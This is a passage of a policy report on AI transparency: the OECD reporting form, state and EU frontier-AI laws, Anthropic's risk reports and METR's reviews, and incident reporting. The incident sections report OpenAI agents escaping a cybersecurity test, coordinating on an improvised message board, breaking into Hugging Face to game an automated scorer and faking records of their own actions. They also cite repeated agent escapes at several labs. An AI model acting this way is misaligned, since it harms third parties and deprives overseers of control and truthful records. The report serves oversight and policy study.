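The OECD launched a new version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026 and demonstrated it on 2 June. According to the OECD (2026), organisations now answer as model developers, application developers or deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their work) and can focus on the questions for their role. The form keeps its seven sections but is simpler, mainly to attract small companies, and it covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Organisations can also refer to tools in an OECD catalogue.

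Organisations from seven countries tested the new version. The OECD's announcement does not give the results, but the changes closely follow participants' 2025 requests for structured answers and separate tracks for different roles. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* gives an estimate of three to four hours for completing the pilot form. A large developer could hardly gather new evidence about its safety practices in that time, so it would mostly summarise existing documents.

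Several questions now combine tick boxes with a text field, which is the most important change for comparability. Readers can count how many organisations report a practice and then read how each one carries it out, as the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) explains.

The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) analyses the first 31 reports on the new form. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks that agents pose, and 16 described how they manage those risks over an agent's lifetime. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the model and the tools and data that the agent can use. The 2025 analysis was less precise and mostly described tendencies.

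The counts show which practices organisations report, but not how well they carry them out. An organisation could truthfully report a practice for identifying risks whether it has a permanent team attacking its agents to find weaknesses or tested one agent for an afternoon. Where a count relies on free-text answers, some organisations may have had the practice and not mentioned it. Each organisation also counts once, whether it is OpenAI or a Korean school, so the share reporting a practice is weak evidence of how the most capable models are managed.

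The new form therefore does more than shorten the text, but its comparable fields mostly show whether a practice exists. Bogen and colleagues had recommended going further, with numerical measurements, examples of good answers and more pointed sub-questions, such as whether safety teams are independent of product teams and who has authority over high-risk decisions. They also advised companies to put information in the report itself instead of linking to it.

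### Who filed again

The OECD asked organisations that wanted to be in its next review to submit reports by 1 September 2026. It received 31 reports between June and September, so at most 31 met the deadline, and it published all of them on 2 October. Four more appeared in November. The OECD has since said that its next analytical report will cover reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first round had filed again by the end of November, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, SoftBank, AI21 Labs and six others had not. Their reports were more than a year old but still on the OECD's public list. Old reports are useful for studying change, but readers need to know when a company has missed its annual update.

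The sixteen that did update used a different form, so any change in their answers may reflect new practices or new questions. The Stanford team created the same problem when it rewrote most of its indicators in 2025. Bogen and colleagues suggested a stable core of questions, with separate parts that the OECD could update. They also suggested that organisations could update their reports after a major incident or a large advance in a system's abilities, rather than on a fixed date.

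More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use the new form, but only about 20 had done so by the end of November. Amazon and Mistral were among those that had not. Pledging to report is easy, and the OECD has no penalty for breaking the pledge. The 2025 commitments were kept much more often, perhaps because they came from a few large companies that had more to lose from a public failure.

Recruitment by the country chairing the G7 seems to matter too. No French organisation reported in the first round. In 2026, when France held the presidency and hosted the launch, nine of the 31 reports were French. Many were from small companies, which fits the OECD's aim of broader participation but adds little information about the most capable models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the only developers in Stanford's 2025 index that have used the new form.

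### Checks, scores and the case for staying voluntary

The framework lacks several of the design features that improved aid and mining data. The OECD does not compare a company's answers with a second record, although one sometimes exists. In its 2025 report, OpenAI named outside organisations that had tested its models, including the American and British AI safety institutes and the research groups METR and Apollo. A reader could look for those testers' own accounts. Bogen and colleagues recommended that companies state which parts of their report an independent party has audited, who did it, when, and what they found. This would tell readers where to look, though the OECD would not itself be auditing the reports.

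Nobody scores the reports either. When the Tokyo researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in June 2025, several participants strongly objected that simple rankings would distort companies' incentives, discourage them from taking part, and lead them to write reports for show. The OECD's summary adds that a ranking could penalise honesty.

Scoring could discourage honesty, because a company that admits a weakness would lose points to one that leaves it out. A ranking could also reduce participation, and far fewer companies agreed to report for Stanford's 2025 index than for the one before. But repeated scoring made aid donors publish more, and anyone could score the published Hiroshima reports without the companies' consent. The scorer would have to judge prose, at least until more of the answers are in fixed fields.

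Without some means of comparison, careful companies get little credit. Bogen and colleagues point out that this gives them less reason to take part, while companies with poor practices have reason to resist any change that would expose them. They suggest that governments and large customers could favour organisations with good reports when buying AI systems or awarding funding. The Dutch and British conditions on aid grants are moderate evidence that this would bring more organisations in, but they could still file thin reports to qualify unless someone checked the content.

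The OECD defends a voluntary system as a supplement to regulation. It argues that published reports let companies learn from one another and turn international principles into practice across many countries at once. Its mandate was also limited, since the G7 had asked it to monitor voluntary adoption of a voluntary code. Participants in the Tokyo study benefited from the loose definition of advanced AI, which let organisations that work with small models take part. The researchers warned that too much standardisation might drive some organisations away.

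This argument is reasonable for the smaller organisations, many of which have never published anything about how they manage AI. It is weaker for frontier developers, which already publish long documents and can leave the framework whenever reporting becomes awkward. The OECD also states that taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework. Charities that reported aid to the Dutch government did best when one IATI file replaced their other reports, but a developer that is legally required to report on its safety practices must do so separately, which makes the OECD's form the easier one to neglect.

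## Safety frameworks and risk reports: from company promises to legal duties

Frontier developers' legal duties also began as voluntary promises. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI. Four more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to name the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to report on how they were following their frameworks, unless doing so would increase the risks or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.

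About a dozen of the 20 companies had published a framework by the deadline, many of them only in the last two weeks. xAI published a draft, and Mistral published nothing. The fixed date seems to have prompted AI companies to publish, much as assessment dates prompted aid donors.

The frameworks were hard to compare because the commitments listed topics but no common fields or definitions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each invented their own scale of danger levels, so readers could not tell whose levels were stricter. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve frameworks against risk management practice in other safety-critical industries, and none scored above 35%. Most companies had not put a number on the risk they would accept or stated what would make them pause development.

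### What three laws require

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. Its opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating changes, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and replaced it with one that repeats much of California's wording. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

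The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the capabilities to pose such a risk (quoted in Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). The Act's duties are broad, and a code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Developers can sign the code or show in another way that they comply with the Act. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

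| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same | More than 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the Commission |
| Fuller duties for | Developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | No revenue test |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Public documents | Safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | The same | Summaries, if needed to assess or reduce the risks |
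| Private filings | Summary of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | The same, and an ownership statement every two years | Full framework, and a full report on each model |
| Recipient of filings | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Updates | Yearly review of the framework; changes public within 30 days, with reasons | The same | New model report at least every six months for the most capable models |
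| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher |

Both states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including its thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its models internally. All three regimes also require developers to report serious incidents.

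In the transparency report for each model, every frontier developer must give its website, a means of contact, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. A developer may put all of this in a system card. The basic facts are easy to compare, but the four summaries, which matter much more for safety, have no prescribed form.

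Both states let a developer redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Under the EU code, by contrast, developers send the AI Office the full text, unless national security law prevents it, and can leave sensitive material out of the public summary.

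### What the laws leave to developers

The two American laws turn a company's promises into legal duties, but the company still writes the promises. A large developer can be liable for not complying with its own framework, so a precise commitment is riskier to publish than a vague one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows Anthropic closely, called the rewritten version of its framework "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and thought it contained little that would bind the company. Anthropic may have had reasons other than liability for the rewrite, but every developer the laws cover has the same incentive to be vague.

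Neither state requires an outside audit. New York's legislators considered requiring one, but the final act left it out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A developer only has to describe how it uses outside assessors, so one that used none could comply by saying so. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine would be about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold for a large developer.

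Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Private lawsuits might add some pressure. Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is common, so even voluntary standards can carry legal weight. They cite a 1932 ruling that held a tugboat company responsible for not carrying a working radio, though few tugs had one. No published case has yet tested this argument on a safety framework.

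In both states, a developer "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to others, so a model that a company uses only internally needs no transparency report. The public sees the framework's general account of how the company manages internal risks, and the state receives a confidential summary of the company's assessments. Both states exempt these summaries from public records requests, so outsiders cannot find out how complete they are, or even whether a company sent one.

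New York's law is slightly firmer on these points. A California developer can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing, whereas in New York the regulator has to agree. New York also requires large developers to share the cost of running the regulator's office, whereas donors could choose whether to pay when the Aid Transparency Index began charging them. Compulsory fees give the regulator stable funding that no company can withdraw.

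There was still no federal equivalent in August 2026. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counted three states with framework laws and reported that Congress was weighing many bills. ARI also said that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models based on criteria it had not specified. If so, the federal government was exercising far more control than either state, without any public rule about what developers had to disclose.

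ARI objects that the state laws do not guarantee adequate frameworks. It wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards, examine each large developer, and publish every framework in one catalogue. A single catalogue would avoid the problem with Canada's payment reports, which are scattered across company websites.

### What Anthropic published in 2026

Anthropic publishes more than either state requires. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, commits it to regular risk reports on both the models it has released and those it uses only internally. It published the first in February 2026 and the second in August.

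The August report runs to 186 pages. Mowshowitz had expected little from these reports, but this one won him over. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that the company was revealing a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that it did not have to disclose. Both he and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal security blog rud.is, also discuss what the report covers. Its four main subjects are misalignment (models acting on harmful aims of their own), automated research, and two classes of chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz criticised the report for omitting cyberattacks, which California's definition of catastrophic risk includes.

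The second edition corrected the first. According to rud.is, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also revised its view of the less novel chemical and biological threats, after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter). Companies seldom publish such errors, and a regular report gives them an occasion to do so. The gap also means that readers of the February edition had relied on a safeguard that was not fully working.

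The two editions are harder to compare than their matching headings suggest, because the same wording can describe a different level of risk if the company has moved a threshold in between. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August at least opens with a list of changes to the company's thresholds for automated research and for new chemical and biological weapons, to the dates each report covers, and to the rules on redaction and review. It also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this is not an outside check.

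To compare companies, someone has to ask them all the same questions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. The report states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It is a pilot and covers only one kind of risk, but it is closer to a common report than anything the four companies write separately.

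System cards also vary in how much they reveal about outside testing. METR (2026) contributed a summary to the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September. METR had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and ten working days of access to the model. It drafted the text, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version. Readers learned about the access and the editing because METR chose to describe them. California requires a large developer to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but one sentence naming METR might satisfy that requirement.

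### One report for three regulators

Frontier developers run their best models internally for weeks before the public can use them, according to Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. The guide, published in April 2026 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a common standard for reporting the risks of internal use. A developer could use the standard to meet the requirements of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code.

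A common document could easily cover the two American laws, because their clauses on internal use are almost identical. Both require a large developer's framework to explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Both also require summaries of the assessments. The EU code calls for a fuller report on each model, so a common document would have to be detailed enough for the EU and short enough to serve as a summary in California and New York.

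A usable template would need some fixed fields. A company might list each model in internal use, the date most staff gained access, what the model can do without human approval, how much of its activity the company monitors, and what incidents occurred. The access date reveals little about methods, but according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it was among the most useful facts in METR's later study of Anthropic because it put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

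A shared template would spare companies from writing three reports. It would also help regulators compare developers, which is hard when each one designs its own summary. A think tank cannot make anyone use its template, but New York's office has the power to make rules and could adopt one. Even then, only officials would see the results, and the template would not show whether the answers were true.

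### Checking Anthropic's August report

METR has checked Anthropic's claims several times, with different access and terms. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work inside Anthropic. METR read five passages omitted from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used the models. METR thought that the survey had too few respondents and coarse questions, and that the framing of the questions also mattered. Earlier METR research had found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. The section also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published.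 METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* does not assess whether keeping that evidence private was appropriate.

For the August edition, METR reviewed two sections separately. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it asked only for minor changes and redacted nothing. The reviewers kept all their conclusions.

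The review of the section on automated research, which covered how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI, was much more thorough. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold for this in Anthropic's framework. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to be improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI's contribution is a plausible cause.

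METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people's work and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and forecasts. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected.

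METR could then compare two versions of the same report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

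The public wording, "less than two", matched the company's central estimate but gave readers little information. A developer whose research had sped up by a factor of 1.2 could have written the same thing as one at 1.97, though only the second would be about to cross its own threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then.

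METR published its own estimate on the same day, 5 November. Most of the team judged that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or of 3. The public evidence is a composite of many benchmarks, on which scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

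Those public figures alone do not settle whether the company had crossed the threshold, and the rest of METR's case is private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

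Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the redacted evidence. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. By then, Anthropic had told potential investors, in its filing to sell shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Since the first warning came before METR published, the review may not have caused the change. Legal liability also affects the wording of such filings, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in one.

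### The case for secrecy

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

This is a stronger argument for secrecy than companies usually have. When an oil company publishes a payment, the harm from disclosure falls mainly on the company. If a developer revealed which uses of AI had sped up its research the most, its rivals could copy them, and everyone would have less time to deal with the risks that the report describes. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so outsiders can't tell from the explanation alone which purpose a given redaction serves. METR recorded the company's reason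 without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

A checked summary can replace the evidence better for some kinds of claim than for others. Readers need little trust in METR's judgement to accept its comparison of the public and private wording, because METR quoted both versions. They can see the difference without the company revealing any research method. A checker can also confirm facts such as whether a company ran a test, when staff first used a model, or whether a published number matches internal records. Liberia's EITI administrators did this kind of work when they compared receipts that the public never saw.

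A summary is a poorer substitute for the evidence when the evidence is ambiguous. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. The 80% estimate is a judgement based on that evidence, and another team might have read the same documents and put AI's share at 50%. The public cannot tell how far apart two careful teams would be. A second evaluator working separately with the same access would show how much the estimate depends on who makes it.

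Even a good reviewer can assess only what the company shows it. METR said that the practices it used in its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review. METR relies on companies for access, and it also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among those it has worked with on pilot assessments. Its willingness to publish an unwelcome finding about Anthropic is reassuring, but no law would stop a company that disliked the result from declining the next review.

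Some of the secrecy seems avoidable. If Anthropic had published its central estimate and range in August, readers would have learned that it was close to the threshold without learning anything about its methods. METR's review later made the 1.97 figure public. A reporting standard could require companies to publish a number wherever their framework sets a numerical threshold, and to explain how they reached that number in a confidential annex.

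### Different detail for different readers

In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed graded reporting, in which only governments would receive the full detail. To discourage free riding, a developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. Independent experts would have to keep information secure and bring expertise that governments lack.

It is hard to decide what counts as information about risk. Kolt and colleagues give the example of techniques for making a model follow its developer's intentions, which reduce risk but also make the model more capable. METR's evidence is an even harder case. The speed of Anthropic's research is a warning sign that outside experts would need to see, but competitors would want the explanation for it. Sorting whole documents by category cannot resolve this. Someone has to separate the results from the methods behind them, item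 by item, and the company should not be the only one doing it.

The proposal also depends on governments being able to use the information they receive. Kolt and colleagues want recipients to have secure systems, technical skill, legal authority to act and independence, and they suggest sending cyber and biological information to specialist agencies. California's law sends confidential summaries to an office whose main job is disaster response, and New York's sends them to a financial regulator. Either office could hire experts, but neither law requires developers to submit the underlying evidence with the summary, so an official might read only "not yet by a factor of 2" and know no more than the public.

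Some people want Congress to obtain the evidence directly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as a condition of getting METR's report at all, but urged Congress to read the full version and supported a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could establish what the company knew at one moment, but it would not show how fast research was moving six months later, or at OpenAI and Google.

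ARI's plan would make the access routine. Every quarter, large developers would send a federal regulator confidential figures on the automation of their research, based on metrics an auditor could check, and they would report any material change within four business days. Government examiners would inspect each company's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks, and the regulator would publish an annual report on the whole industry. If enough qualified private verifiers emerged, they could take over part of the work. Each developer would eventually have two verifiers for every type of risk, one it chose and one the government assigned, so no company could rely entirely on a verifier it had picked.

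## Reporting AI safety incidents

A risk report comes out on a known date, but an incident report appears only if something goes wrong and someone notices it, decides that it counts, and accepts the legal risk of disclosing it. Payments are simpler to report. When an oil company pays a royalty, the company and the treasury each record the amount and date, so nobody doubts that the payment took place. When an AI agent gets around its restrictions, the only trace may be a few odd lines in a log, and two engineers can read them and disagree about whether anything important happened.

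The legal risk differs too. A royalty payment is lawful in itself, whereas a company that reports an incident usually admits that a safeguard failed, and a prosecutor or an injured customer can use the report as evidence.

### What counts, and how soon a report is due

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". In the text that AGORA reproduces, most of the definition applies only after serious harm. It covers death or injury caused by tampering with model weights, theft of weights, or loss of control of a model, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. The only event that counts before anyone is hurt is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

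Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, report that New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law define the term identically. They object that governments learn little from a law limited to mass harm that they would not have learned anyway. New York's original act had a wider definition, still on the New York State Senate website, that included a model acting autonomously if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The 2026 amendment dropped that definition.

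The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes a single death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights to an outside system.

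| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | When it learns of its model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
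| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | The same | Chain of events, harm, model, response and cause, with updates until the case closes |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 | No regular publication |

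If people are in imminent danger, both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the 72-hour period, so a developer cannot delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation.

Members of the public can also file reports, but the state offices only have to review those from developers. Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests. Because there are so few frontier developers, an anonymised summary will either contain very little information or make it easy to guess who reported.

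### A common template and the public databases

The OECD published a common template for AI incident reports in February 2025, so that records from different countries could be compared. Its 29 fields, seven of them compulsory, cover details such as the severity and type of harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. The OECD separates incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. Governments do not have to use the template, and the reporting sections of the Californian and New York laws do not mention it.

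Researchers rely on databases built from news reports. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that opened in 2020, passed 1,000 entries in 2025. Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents and hazards in news articles, and has recorded thousands of them. The totals differ largely because editors choose the entries in the AI Incident Database.

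Both databases omit incidents that journalists don't report. English-language news and famous companies are likely to be overrepresented, and an event inside a company won't appear until someone leaks or announces it. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Reuters reported only in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. A database that dates entries by when the news broke would list that event under September instead of May.

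### The Hugging Face break-in: who disclosed what

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, coordinating through a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's software repository.

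Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July because agents were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure, but nobody connected this with Hugging Face at the time.

The two companies linked the agents to the attack by comparing records. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face published its technical account on 29 July, and OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August.

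OpenAI's report shows that staff had noticed parts of the problem much earlier. Agents began leaving each other messages in May, and around 26 May an internal team saw the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July the company found that agents had gained administrator control of the repository. It closed the repository, reported a flaw to the software's maker the next day, and resumed testing on 7 July. The incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

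OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Several people noticed signals, but nobody with authority decided that they amounted to an incident until Hugging Face had already been hacked.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the report also left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents and all of the code that Hugging Face had published in its own account.

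### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. It is the source of the figure of 700 attackers among the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board.

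METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked, not to steal the test's answers, as early accounts, including Arnold and Llerena's, had described. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. They also researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful fakes, all on a small scale.

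METR's researchers spent six days on site, and OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded the May events, the attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI could redact anything non-public, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and these agents were often unreliable.

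METR also disclosed that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says this affected some of its judgements in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. OpenAI's own report, which METR did not verify, is therefore the main public account of the missed warnings.

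### Was a report legally due?

| Definition | The July break-in | The message board in May |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Disputed; California's office decided that it did not qualify | Almost certainly not |
| EU code of practice | Probably a serious cybersecurity breach, if the AI Act covers the models | Unlikely |
| OECD | Incident, if the damage counts as harm to property | Hazard |
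| AI Incident Database | Yes | Arguably, as a near miss, once it became public |

New York's law was not yet in force, so California's was the American law that mattered most in July. Three of the four kinds of incident it defines require death, injury or mass damage, and none of these had occurred. Whether anything had to be reported therefore depends on the fourth kind, which concerns deception.

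In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's findings on faked records make the case for deception much stronger. But the agents were trying to fool the scorer, and a lawyer could argue that this is different from subverting OpenAI's monitoring. The exemption for tests probably does not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill against assigned targets, not deception or attacks on a real company.

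Arnold and Llerena think that a materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, since nobody was injured and the financial harm was limited. But there is a fair argument that the incident met it. OpenAI called the attack the first known case of a group of agents acting offensively without authorisation, and warned other organisations to prepare for similar attacks. This suggests that the company had learned something about its models' potential for large-scale harm.

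California's Office of Emergency Services took the narrower view. One of its deputy directors told a legislative hearing on 10 August, 16 days before METR's findings came out, that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena consider this circular, because officials need a report's details to decide whether the law requires the report.

Under the EU code, OpenAI would have had to report the incident by 25 July, five days after it learned that its models were involved. But the AI Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking. Because the AI Office does not routinely publish these reports, outsiders cannot tell how it treated the case.

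OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July came before all of these deadlines. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes by their own agents within days, and none of the events triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Voluntary disclosure was faster than the law, but Hugging Face had already published its account, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping quiet.

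### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face hack, and tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state wants a court order, restitution and penalties of $2,500 per violation. Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

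According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint alleges that OpenAI then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and a new framework for identifying and disclosing misaligned behaviour.

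No court has ruled on these claims. If they are right, California learned the number 80 from an investigation rather than through its incident reporting law, and the details remained with the company. The suit may also make other developers wary of keeping a thorough list of their failures, since a prosecutor could quote the total against them. Bonta would answer that OpenAI would have done better to be candid, since his complaint is partly about withholding information.

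### More reports can mean more harm or better reporting

Suppose a developer's agents break out of their restrictions 200 times in a year and its monitoring catches 10% of these cases, so it reports 20. The next year, better training halves the number of escapes to 100, but better monitoring catches 60% of them. The developer therefore reports 60 escapes, three times as many as the year before.

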